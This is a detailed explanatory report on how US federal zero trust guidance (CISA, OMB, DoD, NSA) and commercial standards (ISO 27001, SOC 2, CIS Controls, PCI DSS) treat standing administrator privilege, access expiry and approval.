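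The most relevant function is Access Management, in the identity pillar. CISA added it in version 2.0 of the model, released in April 2023. GovCIO Media's *CISA Updates Zero Trust Maturity Model to Align with White House Directives* reported that this version also has one more stage than the 2021 original. The added stage, Initial, is the first in which access expires.

### An administrator's day at each stage

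Suppose the engineer who looks after the flood-warning database has a repair to do between two and four in the afternoon.

At the Traditional stage of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, the agency "authorizes permanent access with periodic review". An administrator who needs full rights for a repair still has them after the work is done, so someone who steals her credentials can use those rights even when she isn't working. A reviewer might approve her access weeks later because she is still on the team. CISA doesn't specify how often the review should happen.

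At Initial, her access "expires with automated review". CISA doesn't explain this phrase or set a period. An agency might give her rights for 90 days and have software check that she still works on the database before renewing them. She would work just as she does at Traditional, but if she changed jobs, her rights would lapse even if nobody noticed. But if the software renews the rights of everyone still on the team, she has standing privilege in practice for as long as she stays. A two-hour period would also fit CISA's wording and would protect the database far better.

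At the Advanced stage, the agency grants access based on need, for one session at a time, and tailors it to particular actions and resources. An employee starts the day with no administrator rights. When she needs the database, she requests access and receives it for one session, with permission to run repair commands but not, for example, to export the warnings. If she logs out, she has to ask again. This is the first stage that rules out standing privilege, although an agency that let sessions run for a week would gain little from it.

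At the Optimal stage, the agency uses automation to grant "just-in-time and just-enough access tailored to individual actions". Software might check the fault report, the duty roster and the condition of an administrator's laptop, let her run the repair, and withdraw the permission when she finishes. Restarting the server would need a separate grant. She might hardly notice these checks, since she doesn't have to wait for anyone.

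| Stage | Privileged access | Access to data | Opening and closing privileged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Permanent, with periodic review | Static controls | By hand |
| Initial | Expires, with automated review | Some automated controls, with elements of least privilege | By hand |
| Advanced | By need and session, for particular actions and resources | Automated controls, with time limits "where applicable" | By hand |
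| Optimal | Automated, just-in-time and just-enough | Automated, just-in-time and just-enough, with continuous review | Automated |

CISA expects agencies to automate the management of privileged accounts last. Its description of the Advanced maturity stage is unclear, because it has agencies manage privileged users manually but also automate the management of "all identities", which presumably means all other identities.

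CISA's stage names don't match those in other models. CISA first uses the term "just-in-time" at the last of its four stages, while NSA first uses it at its third. Yet CISA's Advanced stage already describes need-based access that ends with the session. RAND uses CISA's stages in its security levels for model weights, so these details also matter outside government.

### Access to data and production systems

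CISA's Data Access function covers permission to read, write or copy data, and to grant access to others. The model introduces time limits for this function at the Advanced stage, one stage later than for privileged access, and only "where applicable". An agency at the Initial stage in both the Identity and Data pillars could end an engineer's administrator rights after 90 days but let an analyst indefinitely keep permission to copy the whole database. The limit on data access matters more for data that an organization can't get back once someone has copied it.

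The model also makes some privileged access unnecessary. At the Advanced stage, developers lose the production access they once used to install code. At the Optimal stage, administrators also lose access to the deployment environments, and automated processes install the code. If the engineer's repair is a software fix, she edits the code without logging in to the server, so there is no login to put a time limit on. But anyone who can change the code or the installation process can now do as much damage as an administrator could before.

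### No second approver at any stage

No stage in any pillar of the maturity model requires a second human approver. The nearest provision is a separation of duties at the Advanced stage, where agencies use "distinct and coordinated teams" for development, security and operations.

CISA writes that "the agency" authorizes access, but doesn't specify whether a manager, a colleague or a program makes the decision. At the Advanced level, a colleague could read the engineer's request and approve it. It is less clear whether that would meet the Optimal level, where the agency "uses automation to authorize" access. An agency could reasonably call it automation if software enforced the colleague's decision, but the more natural reading is that software makes the decision too. Under that reading, an agency that required a human approver might look less mature than one that let software decide.

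The automated checks are weak against insiders. A dishonest engineer who files a plausible request during her shift, from her own laptop, would pass them. CISA addresses this at the Optimal stage with continuous monitoring, including analysis of unusual behaviour. That might catch her if she starts copying tables she has never opened, but probably not if the harmful command looks like part of the repair.

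### What M-22-09 made mandatory

Memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), gave federal agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024 (30 September 2024) to reach specific zero trust goals. Shalanda Young issued it as acting director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to carry out part of Executive Order 14028. Agencies had 30 days to name someone to lead the work and 60 days to send OMB and CISA a plan.

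Most of the identity requirements concern how people prove who they are. Agencies must run central identity systems that their applications can use. Staff, contractors and partners must log in with multifactor authentication that resists phishing, such as a government smart card, because a fake website can trick people into giving away a one-time code. When they authorize a user, agencies must also consider at least one fact about the device, such as whether its software is up to date.

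M-22-09 also requires agencies to encrypt web traffic inside their own networks, keep a full inventory of their devices, and log attempts to read encrypted data in commercial clouds. Agencies must keep these logs in a separate system so that they survive if an intruder takes over the application. The logs help agencies detect misuse of privileged access, but they don't limit the access itself.

An appendix to M-22-09 lists 19 tasks for agencies, none of which concerns expiring access, just-in-time elevation or a second approver. The memo comes closest to these controls in a passage on authorization, which mostly uses "should" where the requirements use "must". Agencies should evaluate every access request, be able to re-evaluate a session while it is running, and move from fixed roles towards more detailed and dynamic permissions. If a request looks too risky, an agency could limit access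 "until confirmation that the user requested action is appropriate". The memo doesn't specify who should confirm this, so confirmation by the engineer who made the request might be enough.

An agency could therefore meet every deadline in M-22-09 and still leave the engineer with permanent administrator rights, as long as she logs in with a smart card from a known laptop. Those measures do reduce the risk of an outsider exploiting her standing privilege, because they make her credentials harder to steal and to use from another device.

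Central identity systems also make expiry easier to add later. If the engineer has rights in 40 systems that each keep their own list of users, someone has to build expiry 40 times. Young similarly writes that a large agency can disable departing employees' accounts promptly only if it has consolidated its logins.

The order of events partly explains why expiry is missing. In January 2022, CISA's model did not yet have the Access Management function or the Initial stage. Young arranged the goals under CISA's five pillars but didn't require agencies to reach any of the model's stages, and called the strategy "a starting point". OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, a web page about the memorandum, describes the aim as "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity". CISA then reviewed the agencies' M-22-09 plans while revising the model, according to its *Zero Trust Maturity Model Response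 to Comments* (2023). By the time CISA described privileged access that expires, agencies had already planned their work without it.

### Privileged access tools and short-lived credentials

M-22-09 has one paragraph on PAM tools. It mainly restricts one use of tools that issue "ephemeral single-factor credentials", meaning short-lived credentials that work without a second proof of identity.

M-22-09 tells agencies not to use privileged access management (PAM) tools that issue temporary passwords as a general substitute for multifactor authentication, or as the routine way into old systems that they ought to modernize. For example, a PAM tool can give an engineer a mainframe password that works for only one hour, so a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. But if the mainframe requires nothing else, anyone who has the password during that hour can log in. The memo still calls these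 tools "an important tool" for high-privilege systems that agencies can't easily modernize soon.

This is a warning against using expiry in place of a proper identity check, not against time-bound access in general, and it seems right. If the engineer logs in to a modern database with her smart card and receives administrator rights for two hours, she has passed the identity check and the access still ends. Young neither requires nor discourages that arrangement.

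### What still binds agencies

CISA tells agencies not to treat the model as "a strict set of requirements", but OMB guidance and audits give it some indirect force. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) requires agencies to keep increasing their zero trust maturity, even though the 2024 deadline has passed. OMB has also told them to document how mature their most important systems are, and auditors use CISA's model to check this. However, agencies have no deadline for reaching a particular stage. An agency could show progress every year by improving its device inventory without changing how it manages administrator access.

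CISA's web page for the model has appeared under an archive label, so it is unclear whether the model still applies. OMB has also been withdrawing older cybersecurity memoranda. In January 2026 it rescinded two on secure software, M-22-18 and M-23-16, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). In May it replaced its logging rules, M-21-31, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). M-22-09 told agencies to follow those logging rules, so that part now refers to a rescinded document.

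The rest of M-22-09 appears to stand, and version 2.0 of the model is still in use. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, assessed agencies against OMB's guidance and CISA's model. CISA was still publishing zero trust guidance in June. *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one such guide, on replacing older network protections.

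The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, also repeats the four access stages in its 2026 technical reference. CMS's *Zero Trust Maturity Identity Pillar* lists three of the agency's own rules beneath those stages. They cover having a valid purpose for access, who administers privileges and who manages identities. None of their titles mentions expiry, although CMS notes that its lists of rules are not comprehensive.

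### Agencies' progress

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) covers 22 large civilian agencies, but not the Defense Department, which has a separate scheme. As of August 2026, almost two years after the deadline in M-22-09, only five of the 22 had fully addressed the OMB and NIST guidance that GAO selected. GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17. Officials' reasons for the gaps included a shortage of staff and money.

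*Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) names the five as GSA, the Social Security Administration and the Departments of Transportation, Veterans Affairs and Labor. The headline overstates the finding, because GAO assessed the agencies' plans, not their implementation. Twenty agencies had full plans for zero trust and NASA had a partial one. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had no central plan and was using CISA's model to track its component agencies.

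The figures on maturity are the most relevant to privileged access. Of the 22 agencies, 13 had documented the maturity of all their high-value assets and high-impact systems, six had documented it for some, and three for none. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was among the nine without complete documentation. The guidance required agencies only to record each system's maturity stage, so an agency could comply by accurately recording "Traditional" for every system.

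Each agency's inspector general also evaluates the agency every year. CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) lists M-22-09 among the policies behind the core metrics for those evaluations, so the memorandum still affects what agencies have to show their auditors.

An agency has to know which administrator accounts exist before it can set expiry dates for them, and some agencies haven't finished identifying the "actors" in their systems, a term that covers programs as well as people. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to complete this work.

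## Privileged access in the US Defense Department's zero trust programme

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has a much longer list of zero trust tasks than the 19 in M-22-09, and several directly concern administrator access. The armed services, defence agencies and other components of the department have until 30 September 2027 to complete 91 of the tasks. They must move administrators onto a PAM tool and give them just-in-time access wherever possible. A component could still meet the deadline with some standing privilege left, because the department doesn't define "possible" or limit how long a grant may last.

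### 152 activities at two levels

Congress required the strategy in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the act also gave components a year from the final strategy to submit implementation plans. The strategy itself set the 2027 deadline.

The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Execution Roadmap v1.1* (2024) divides the zero trust programme into 45 capabilities, such as privileged access management, and 152 activities that build them. The 91 activities due by 2027 make up the Target level, and the other 61 make up the Advanced level, which has a notional timeline running to fiscal year 2032.

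The current list of activities is in the Department of Defense's *Roadmap Updates*. Each activity has a description, one or more outcomes, and usually a list of the activities that should come before and after it. The department added an "end state" to the Target activities because the original outcomes left people unsure what each activity was meant to accomplish. It also specified who is responsible. At the Target level, each component has to buy and run its own PAM tool, so how strictly components control privileged access could vary a good deal across the department.

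NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the same activities into five phases. Discovery, Phase One and Phase Two cover the Target level, and Phases Three and Four cover the Advanced level. NSA describes the phases as "not doctrinal", so an activity's level, rather than its phase, determines whether it is due in 2027.

The strategy leaves NSA's director in charge of zero trust guidance for national security systems. CMMC covers contractors' own systems, though NSA also wrote its guidelines for contractors.

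### Activities 1.4.1 to 1.4.4

Imagine that the engineer now works for a defence agency, where she looks after a supply database and belongs permanently to its administrators' group.

Activity 1.4.1 requires the agency to install a PAM tool that supports "all critical privileged use cases". The agency then works out which applications and devices are compatible with it, and moves the applications that are easy to migrate. Compatible applications must at least use the tool to control emergency and built-in accounts, such as the administrator account that comes with a new database. If the engineer uses her own account, she may notice little difference yet.

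Activity 1.4.2 extends the privileged access management (PAM) tool to the more difficult applications. Its only outcome is "Privileged activities are migrated to PAM and access is fully managed." The agency can make exceptions based on risk, but it is supposed to work towards replacing or shutting down applications that don't support the tool.

Activity 1.4.3 is the first of two on real-time approvals and just-in-time analytics, and is at the Advanced level. The agency identifies the accounts, applications and data that pose the greatest risk to its mission. Access through the PAM tool becomes just-in-time and just-enough, and requests go to the tool for "automated approvals and denials". The activity doesn't require a person to approve requests, but they need only be automated "as appropriate", so the agency could still send the riskiest ones to a colleague for approval.

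Activity 1.4.4, also at the Advanced level, connects the tool to software that learns users' normal behaviour. If the engineer usually repairs the database on weekday afternoons, a request in her name at three in the morning might fail. Like CISA's automated checks, this does little to stop a dishonest engineer. None of the four activities requires a second approver.

### Standing privilege at the Target level

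A component that completed only these four activities could keep standing privilege after the deadline. Just-in-time access first appears in 1.4.3, which isn't due in 2027, and 1.4.2 doesn't limit how long access lasts. The component could describe access as "fully managed" if the tool kept the database's administrator password in a vault and released it to the engineer whenever she logged in. The component could monitor her more closely and revoke her access more easily, but someone who stole her login could still use her rights at any hour.

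Some of the department's wording suggests that it intended more than this. It describes the whole capability as the "removal of permanent administrator/elevated privileges", starting with the move to a PAM tool. Under Activity 1.7.1, also at the Target level, components are to remove static privileged users or reduce their permissions where possible. But the outcome of 1.4.2 mentions neither, and the department gives "password vaulting" as one way to control privileged identities.

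Activity 1.2.2 is much more explicit about just-in-time access, but it belongs to a different capability, conditional user access, so someone who reads only the privileged access entries will miss it. It is a Target activity, and one of its outcomes is "All possible applications use JIT/JEA permissions for administrative users." (JIT means just-in-time, and JEA means just-enough administration.) A component that put off all just-in-time access until after 2027 would therefore miss the Target level, even if it had completed 1.4.1 and 1.4.2.

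| Activity | Level | Phase | Outcome for privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.2 | Target | Two | All "possible" applications use just-in-time, just-enough permissions for administrators |
| 1.4.1 | Target | One | PAM tool in place, and compatible applications use it for emergency and built-in accounts |
| 1.4.2 | Target | Two | Privileged activities moved to the tool and access "fully managed" |
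| 1.4.3 | Advanced | Three | Access through the tool is just-in-time and just-enough, with requests automated as appropriate |
| 1.4.4 | Advanced | Four | Behaviour analytics inform approvals |

The wording of 1.2.2 appears to be deliberate, since the same outcome is in an earlier version of the list, the Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Activities*. The current version contains at least one drafting error, because it repeats the description of the user inventory under activity 1.2.1, so it would be unwise to rely too much on a single phrase elsewhere in it.

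This still allows some standing privilege. If an old supply system can't add and remove administrator rights automatically, the component can say that just-in-time access isn't possible there. The outcome also covers only "administrative users", which may exclude an analyst who can copy the whole database or a backup program that can read it, even though both have privileged access. A component could also give the engineer rights for 90 days at a time and call this just-in-time access. That would stretch the term badly, but the department sets no limit that an assessor could cite against it.

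Since 1.2.2 already covers most administrators, 1.4.3 seems mainly to add automated approval. It may also extend just-in-time access to more people and programs. In the Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024), the outcome of 1.4.3 applies to "all privileged access", but the current list omits those words. The department plans to revise the Advanced activities next, so the wording may change again.

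### NSA's implementation guidelines

NSA (2026) released the first two documents in its series of implementation guidelines, the primer and the Discovery guideline, on 14 January 2026. The series covers all 91 Target activities. NSA says it "may" write guidelines for the Advanced phases later, so components have no NSA guidelines for Advanced activities 1.4.3 and 1.4.4.

NSA's *User Pillar* sets out the detailed tasks for administrators. For activity 1.4.2, NSA tells components to use just-in-time methods that grant privileges "only for predetermined periods of time on an as-needed basis". The department's own text for 1.4.2 does not require this. An agency that followed NSA's advice could not leave an engineer with a vaulted password she can use at any time.

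However, NSA describes its recommendations as "not prescriptive or mandatory", and it repeats the department's outcome for 1.4.2 unchanged. Its two questions for checking whether a component is ready cover how the component moves privileged activities to the tool and how it handles applications that don't support the tool, and neither question mentions expiry.

NSA's tasks for 1.2.2 are the closest thing in the programme to instructions for ending standing privilege:

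- Check whether the PAM tool supports just-in-time and just-enough access, and replace it if it doesn't.
- Work out the minimum permissions that each privileged task needs.
- Grant access only when someone needs it, for a limited time "as defined by the Component".
- Set up an approval process for requests.
- Send the tool's logs to the component's security monitoring system, and audit the arrangement regularly, preferably at least once a year.

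Components choose their PAM tool in Phase One, under 1.4.1. NSA's advice on that choice covers compatibility with applications and the department's identity systems, but not just-in-time access. A component that works through the phases in order could therefore buy a tool that can't make access expire, then have to pay to replace it in Phase Two.

NSA doesn't specify who should approve requests. A component could require a colleague's approval, but in NSA's example, software compares an administrator's request with past behaviour and grants temporary access. One of NSA's readiness questions for 1.2.2 concerns only "high-risk" accounts, which is narrower than the department's "all possible applications".

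The guidelines are stricter about exceptions. A component should document each application that can't use the PAM tool, approve or reject the exception, and periodically reassess those it approves. Under 1.4.2, it should also add safeguards such as extra monitoring. NSA doesn't say how often to reassess, so a permanent administrator account on an old system could remain for years.

NSA also recommends separation of duties for the PAM tool itself. The people who administer the tool should not control its monitoring and audit functions, and each task should require separate credentials. A single administrator could still weaken the approval rules, but would find it harder to hide the change.

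### Controls in the zero trust overlays

The overlays link each activity to controls in SP 800-53 and supply some of the missing detail. They attach most of the controls for privileged access management to activity 1.4.1. These include AC-2(7), which covers privileged accounts and is not in any NIST baseline, and controls for logging privileged functions and for extra monitoring of privileged users.

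The Department of Defense sets two time limits for 1.4.1. Under AC-2(2), systems must remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, the same maximum ODNI chose for its insider threat overlays. Under AC-2, someone must tell account managers within four hours when a person leaves, changes jobs or no longer needs an account. Neither limit affects an engineer who stays in her job and uses a permanent account.

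For 1.4.2, the overlays list only AC-6(5), which has no time limit. This supports the view that 1.4.2 doesn't require access to expire.

More surprisingly, the overlays don't attach a time limit to 1.4.3, which covers just-in-time access. For that activity they list AC-6 (least privilege) and controls on audit records, vulnerability scanning and clock synchronization, but not AC-2(6), the NIST control on dynamic privilege management. The department sets a one-second tolerance for system clocks, which helps software end access at a chosen time, but it sets no maximum duration for a grant of administrator rights. For 1.4.4, the overlays list AC-2(12), which requires monitoring for unusual account use.

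The overlays attach AC-2(11), which can limit when and for how long people use an account, to Target activity 1.5.1, which covers managing users as they join, move and leave, but they don't specify the limits. They attach AC-6(7), the review of whether people still need their privileges, to the same activity. The privileged access table contains neither AC-3(2) nor AC-5, so it adds no requirement for dual authorization or separation of duties.

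### Progress towards 2027

The most recent department-wide figure is from February 2025. The Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office calculated then that the department's 58 components had completed 14% of Target activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). That is an average of about 13 of the 91 activities per component. Colonel Gary Kipe, the office's chief of staff, said the department was doing well but "not anywhere close to being done".

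The 14% figure in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) counts only finished activities, although the article presents it as a measure of overall progress. It therefore doesn't include work such as a PAM tool that a component has bought but only half installed. It also doesn't show how many components had finished the activities on privileged access, though the article reported that identity and access management was one of the department's difficulties.

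The department's time estimates suggest that components that start late will struggle to meet the deadline. It gives 12.4 for activity 1.4.1 and 14.4 for 1.4.2, apparently in months, which makes about 27 months if a component does one after the other. In early December 2026, fewer than 10 months remained before the deadline, so a component that had not yet chosen a PAM tool would need to move at almost three times the estimated pace. Activity 1.2.2 takes 22.1 months and follows the user inventory, which takes 25.9, so a component on this schedule had to begin the inventory by about October 2023. The department calls these durations notional, and components can shorten the total by overlapping the work.

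Randy Resnick, who leads the portfolio office, gave a similar warning when about two years remained, telling Defense One (2025) that components were "going to need every bit of those 24 months". GAO reviewed the department's major IT business programs and found four that had no plan to implement zero trust by the 2027 deadline. In March 2026, Jeanette Duncan, chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said of progress on zero trust that "not everybody moved out at the same rate that we did", according to MeriTalk.

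The department has not changed its deadline. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025), Resnick's slides for a December conference, describes the goal as zero trust for IT on all unclassified and secret networks before the end of fiscal year 2027. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still refers to the mandate and describes an AI tool that the Army built to speed up its transition.

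However, some of the groundwork is still at an early stage. In November 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the department's shared networks, was looking for a company to build a prototype identity and access system for the whole department. The agency described such a system as "the critical first layer" of its zero trust architecture (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Components can install PAM tools without it, but NSA expects them to connect those tools to the department's shared identity systems, so some may have to redo part of the work.

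In the same month, news emerged of a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) connects the breach to the approaching deadline. The breach makes the deadline look more urgent, but it doesn't show how much standing privilege remains across the department.

Version 2.0 of the strategy is also late. In September 2025, Resnick expected it by December or January (MeriTalk, 2025). By December, the estimate had moved to around March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). The department does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The new version is supposed to extend zero trust beyond ordinary IT to systems such as industrial controls. For now, components are working from the 2022 strategy and the current list of activities, which sets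 no maximum duration for a grant of administrator rights.

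## ISO 27001, SOC 2, CIS Controls and PCI DSS

ISO 27001, SOC 2, the CIS Controls and PCI DSS are widely used commercial standards that require less than the Defense Department, which expects administrators to use just-in-time access wherever possible. A company can satisfy all four while its database engineer keeps permanent administrator rights that she can use without anyone's approval. PCI DSS has the firmest limits of the four, but they mostly apply to outside vendors and encryption keys.

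### ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion guidance

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that wants a certificate, often because customers ask for one, hires a certification body. The body's auditors check that the company has assessed its risks, chosen controls to deal with them and put those controls into practice.

ISO 27001 lists reference controls in Annex A, but companies don't have to adopt all of them. A company compares the controls it has chosen with the list and records the result in a statement of applicability. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 8.2*, this statement marks each control as included or excluded, with the reason and the state of implementation. A company could therefore try to exclude control 8.2, which covers privileged access rights. Auditors would probably reject the exclusion if the company runs its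 own servers, because somebody needs privileged access to administer them.

If a company includes control 8.2, the control requires only that the allocation and use of privileged access rights "shall be restricted and managed", as quoted in AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.2*. The company could meet this requirement by limiting an engineer's rights to two hours, or by giving her permanent rights that her manager reviews once a year.

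A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, repeats the sentence with "should" in place of "shall" and adds advice on implementing it. People easily confuse the two. For example, High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.2 Privileged Access Rights*, a guide for companies seeking certification, prints the "should" version as the definition in ISO 27001.

The guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 is much closer to just-in-time access than the requirement in ISO 27001. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2*, organizations should grant privileged rights as needed and event by event, only to competent people and only after approval. ISO/IEC 27002 also advises organizations to set rules for when privileged rights expire, but it doesn't specify a period. Organizations should also decide who may approve a grant, though one approver is enough.

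Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27002:2022* (2022), an identical national edition, describes its contents as generic controls with implementation guidance. An auditor therefore can't fail a company just for ignoring the advice on expiry. However, AuditFront interprets control 8.2 to mean that companies "need" time-limited access windows, and an auditor who reads it the same way may ask a company why it has none.

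A company's own access policy can also commit it to time limits. If the policy limits administrator rights to two hours and the PAM tool's records show a grant that lasted a week, the auditor can report that the company isn't following its own control. The auditor can't report this if the policy allows permanent rights.

### SOC 2 and the company's own promises

A SOC 2 examination produces a report rather than a certificate. An accounting firm examines the controls at a service provider, such as a cloud storage company, and gives its opinion on them using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A clean report is one in which the opinion has no reservations.

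Three of the criteria cover access to systems and data:

- CC6.1 requires software, infrastructure and system design that protect information from unauthorized access.
- CC6.2 requires the company to authorize users before giving them credentials, and to remove the credentials when users are no longer authorized.
- CC6.3 requires the company to grant, change and remove access based on roles, responsibilities or the system's design. In doing so it must consider "least privilege and segregation of duties", in the wording that Cyberday's *CC6.3* reproduces.

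None of the three sets a time limit or requires a second person to approve an action. Colby (2023) points out in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that AICPA's document does not define the controls. Each company designs its own, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria.

Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus" that describe what a good control might involve. According to Powerpipe's *CC6.3 The entity authorizes, modifies, or removes access to data*, those for CC6.3 include getting authorization from the owner of the data or system and removing access when someone no longer needs it. Cloudaware's *CC6.3-4 Reviews Access Roles and Rules* reproduces another, which is to review access "on a periodic basis", with no specified interval.

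These points are not requirements. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) states that nobody has to assess whether a company addresses each one, and that management may adapt or replace them. AICPA revised the points in 2022 but did not change the criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the new versions encourage companies to consider vendor and service accounts as well as employees' accounts. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) advised companies and their auditors to work the revised points into their next reports, so in practice the points matter more than their formal status suggests.

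Many of the SOC 2 criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, those objectives relate to the commitments a company has made to its customers, in contracts or public statements, and to how the system must work to keep those commitments. This is the main reason two companies with clean reports can have very different access rules.

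Suppose one company promises its customers that administrator rights end after two hours, and another promises only to restrict access to authorized staff and review their rights every quarter. Both can get a clean report if they keep their promises. But the stricter company may get the worse report if its PAM tool leaves three administrators' rights in place overnight, because the auditor may list those failures. The second company's administrators hold their rights every night without breaking any promise. A company that cares mainly about the report therefore has a reason to promise less.

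The criteria do set some minimum. An auditor should object if every employee has administrator rights, because the company plainly hasn't considered least privilege. But the criteria don't set a maximum number of administrators, and a small team of permanent administrators is common and would be hard to call unreasonable.

SOC 2 reports also come in two types. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the company has designed suitable controls. For the two-hour rule, the auditor might read the policy and look at the PAM tool's settings. A Type 1 report is weak evidence about access, because a company could switch the tool on shortly before the examination and routinely bypass it afterwards. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. The auditor might pick some of the year's grants and check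 that each ended on time.

### What a certificate or clean report proves

A certificate or clean report shows that an outside auditor checked the company against a set of rules. A customer who wants to know whether one engineer can copy a whole database alone also needs to know which rules the company chose and which systems the auditor examined.

An ISO 27001 certificate gives little detail on either question. It describes the scope of the certified management system in general terms. The statement of applicability would show that the company included control 8.2, but the customer would need the access policy to learn how long access rights last.

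A full Type 2 report is more useful because it describes the controls the auditor tested. The customer can see whether the company relies on expiry or on quarterly reviews, and how often the control failed. AICPA's shorter format, SOC 3, gives the auditor's opinion without describing the tests, so someone who reads only that version can't tell a company that relies on expiry from one that relies on quarterly reviews.

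Even a careful test can miss failures. Suppose a company's tool granted administrator rights 1,000 times in a year, and 20 grants never ended. An auditor who checks 25 grants at random has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking a larger sample and examining how the tool ends access would both help. But an intruder needs only one permanent grant, and an auditor's opinion provides reasonable assurance, not proof, that none exist.

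A certificate's scope can matter more than the standard's requirements. If an AI developer's certificate covers the service it sells to businesses but not the research systems where it stores model weights, the certificate is no evidence about access to the weights in those systems.

### CIS Controls

The CIS Controls are a list of recommended security measures, called safeguards, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit. Companies adopt them voluntarily unless a contract or another rule makes them binding. The current version, 8.1, dates from June 2024. Livesay (2024) reported in *Center for Internet Security updates security controls to address CSF 2.0 changes* that this version added material on governance to match a NIST update.

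CIS sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups, so that organizations can decide what to do first. Implementation Group 1 (IG1) is the basic set, which MOREnet's *CIS Critical Controls Version 8.1* describes as essential. IG2 adds more safeguards, and IG3 contains all of them. These are the main ones for privileged access, with their intervals from the online text published by CIS:

| Safeguard | What the organization should do | Groups |
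|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Keep an inventory of accounts and check at least quarterly that active ones are authorized | IG1, IG2, IG3 |
| 5.3 | Delete or disable accounts after 45 days of inactivity, where supported | IG1, IG2, IG3 |
| 5.4 | Restrict administrator rights to dedicated administrator accounts | IG1, IG2, IG3 |
| 6.1 | Follow a documented process for granting access to new staff and people who change roles | IG1, IG2, IG3 |
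| 6.2 | Disable accounts immediately when someone leaves, changes roles or loses their rights | IG1, IG2, IG3 |
| 6.8 | Define the access each role needs and check at least annually that all privileges are authorized | IG3 |

Under CIS Safeguard 5.4, the engineer uses an ordinary account for email and web browsing, and a separate account only for administration. If she opens a malicious attachment, the intruder starts with an account that can't change the database. But her administrator account stays active all week, so she still has standing privilege.

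Safeguard 6.2 ends access after an event rather than after a set time, so it depends on the personnel department telling the security team about every departure and change of role. Under Safeguard 5.1, the inventory should contain each account's start and stop dates, but CIS doesn't ask for software that closes the account on the stop date.

Surprisingly, only IG3 includes 6.8, the safeguard for checking every privilege. Organizations in IG1 and IG2 should check every quarter that their accounts are authorized, but they could follow all of their group's safeguards without ever checking whether an authorized administrator still needs all of her rights. CIS may have reserved 6.8 for IG3 because role-based access is laborious to define and maintain, but a small company could review its few administrators in an afternoon.

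No safeguard in the CIS Controls sections on accounts and access control requires that administrator rights expire after a task or that two people approve an action. Safeguard 6.1 calls for "a documented process" for granting access, preferably an automated one. An organization could include a time limit and a second approver in that process, but it could also satisfy the safeguard with a form that one manager signs.

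### PCI DSS reviews and vendor access

PCI DSS covers organizations that store, process or transmit payment card data, or that could affect its security. The PCI Security Standards Council publishes the standard, but the card brands and acquirers (the banks and firms that process payments for merchants) decide by contract who has to comply and who has to prove it. *Volume VI · PCI DSS v4.0.1 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), an online guide to the standard, describes enforcement as coming "through merchant agreements, not regulation".

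PCI DSS version 4.0.1 is current. The PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on it in June and July 2026, according to its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), so a revision may follow.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is more specific than the other three standards. For the engineer at a retailer that stores card numbers, the main rules are these:

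- Under 7.2.2, her access must match her job and give her the least privileges she needs to do it.
- Under 7.2.3, an authorized person must approve her privileges, and the assessor compares them with the documented approval.
- Under 7.2.4, the retailer must review her account and privileges at least every six months, and management must acknowledge that they remain appropriate.
- Under 8.2.5, the retailer must revoke her access immediately if it terminates her employment.
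- Under 8.2.6, it must remove or disable her account within 90 days if she stops using it.

A retailer whose administrators have permanent rights can meet all of these PCI DSS requirements. The PCI Security Standards Council mentions just-in-time access only in its guidance on requirement 7.2.2, as something companies "may wish to consider", so an assessor can't fail a retailer for deciding against it.

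The six-month review became mandatory only after 31 March 2025. If the engineer moves to the marketing team between reviews and keeps her old rights, the retailer arguably breaches PCI DSS 7.2.2 at once, because the rights no longer match her job, but someone still has to notice the mismatch. CIS 6.2 is stricter because it calls for immediate action when someone changes roles. For accounts used by programs, PCI DSS lets the retailer choose the review interval and justify it with a risk analysis.

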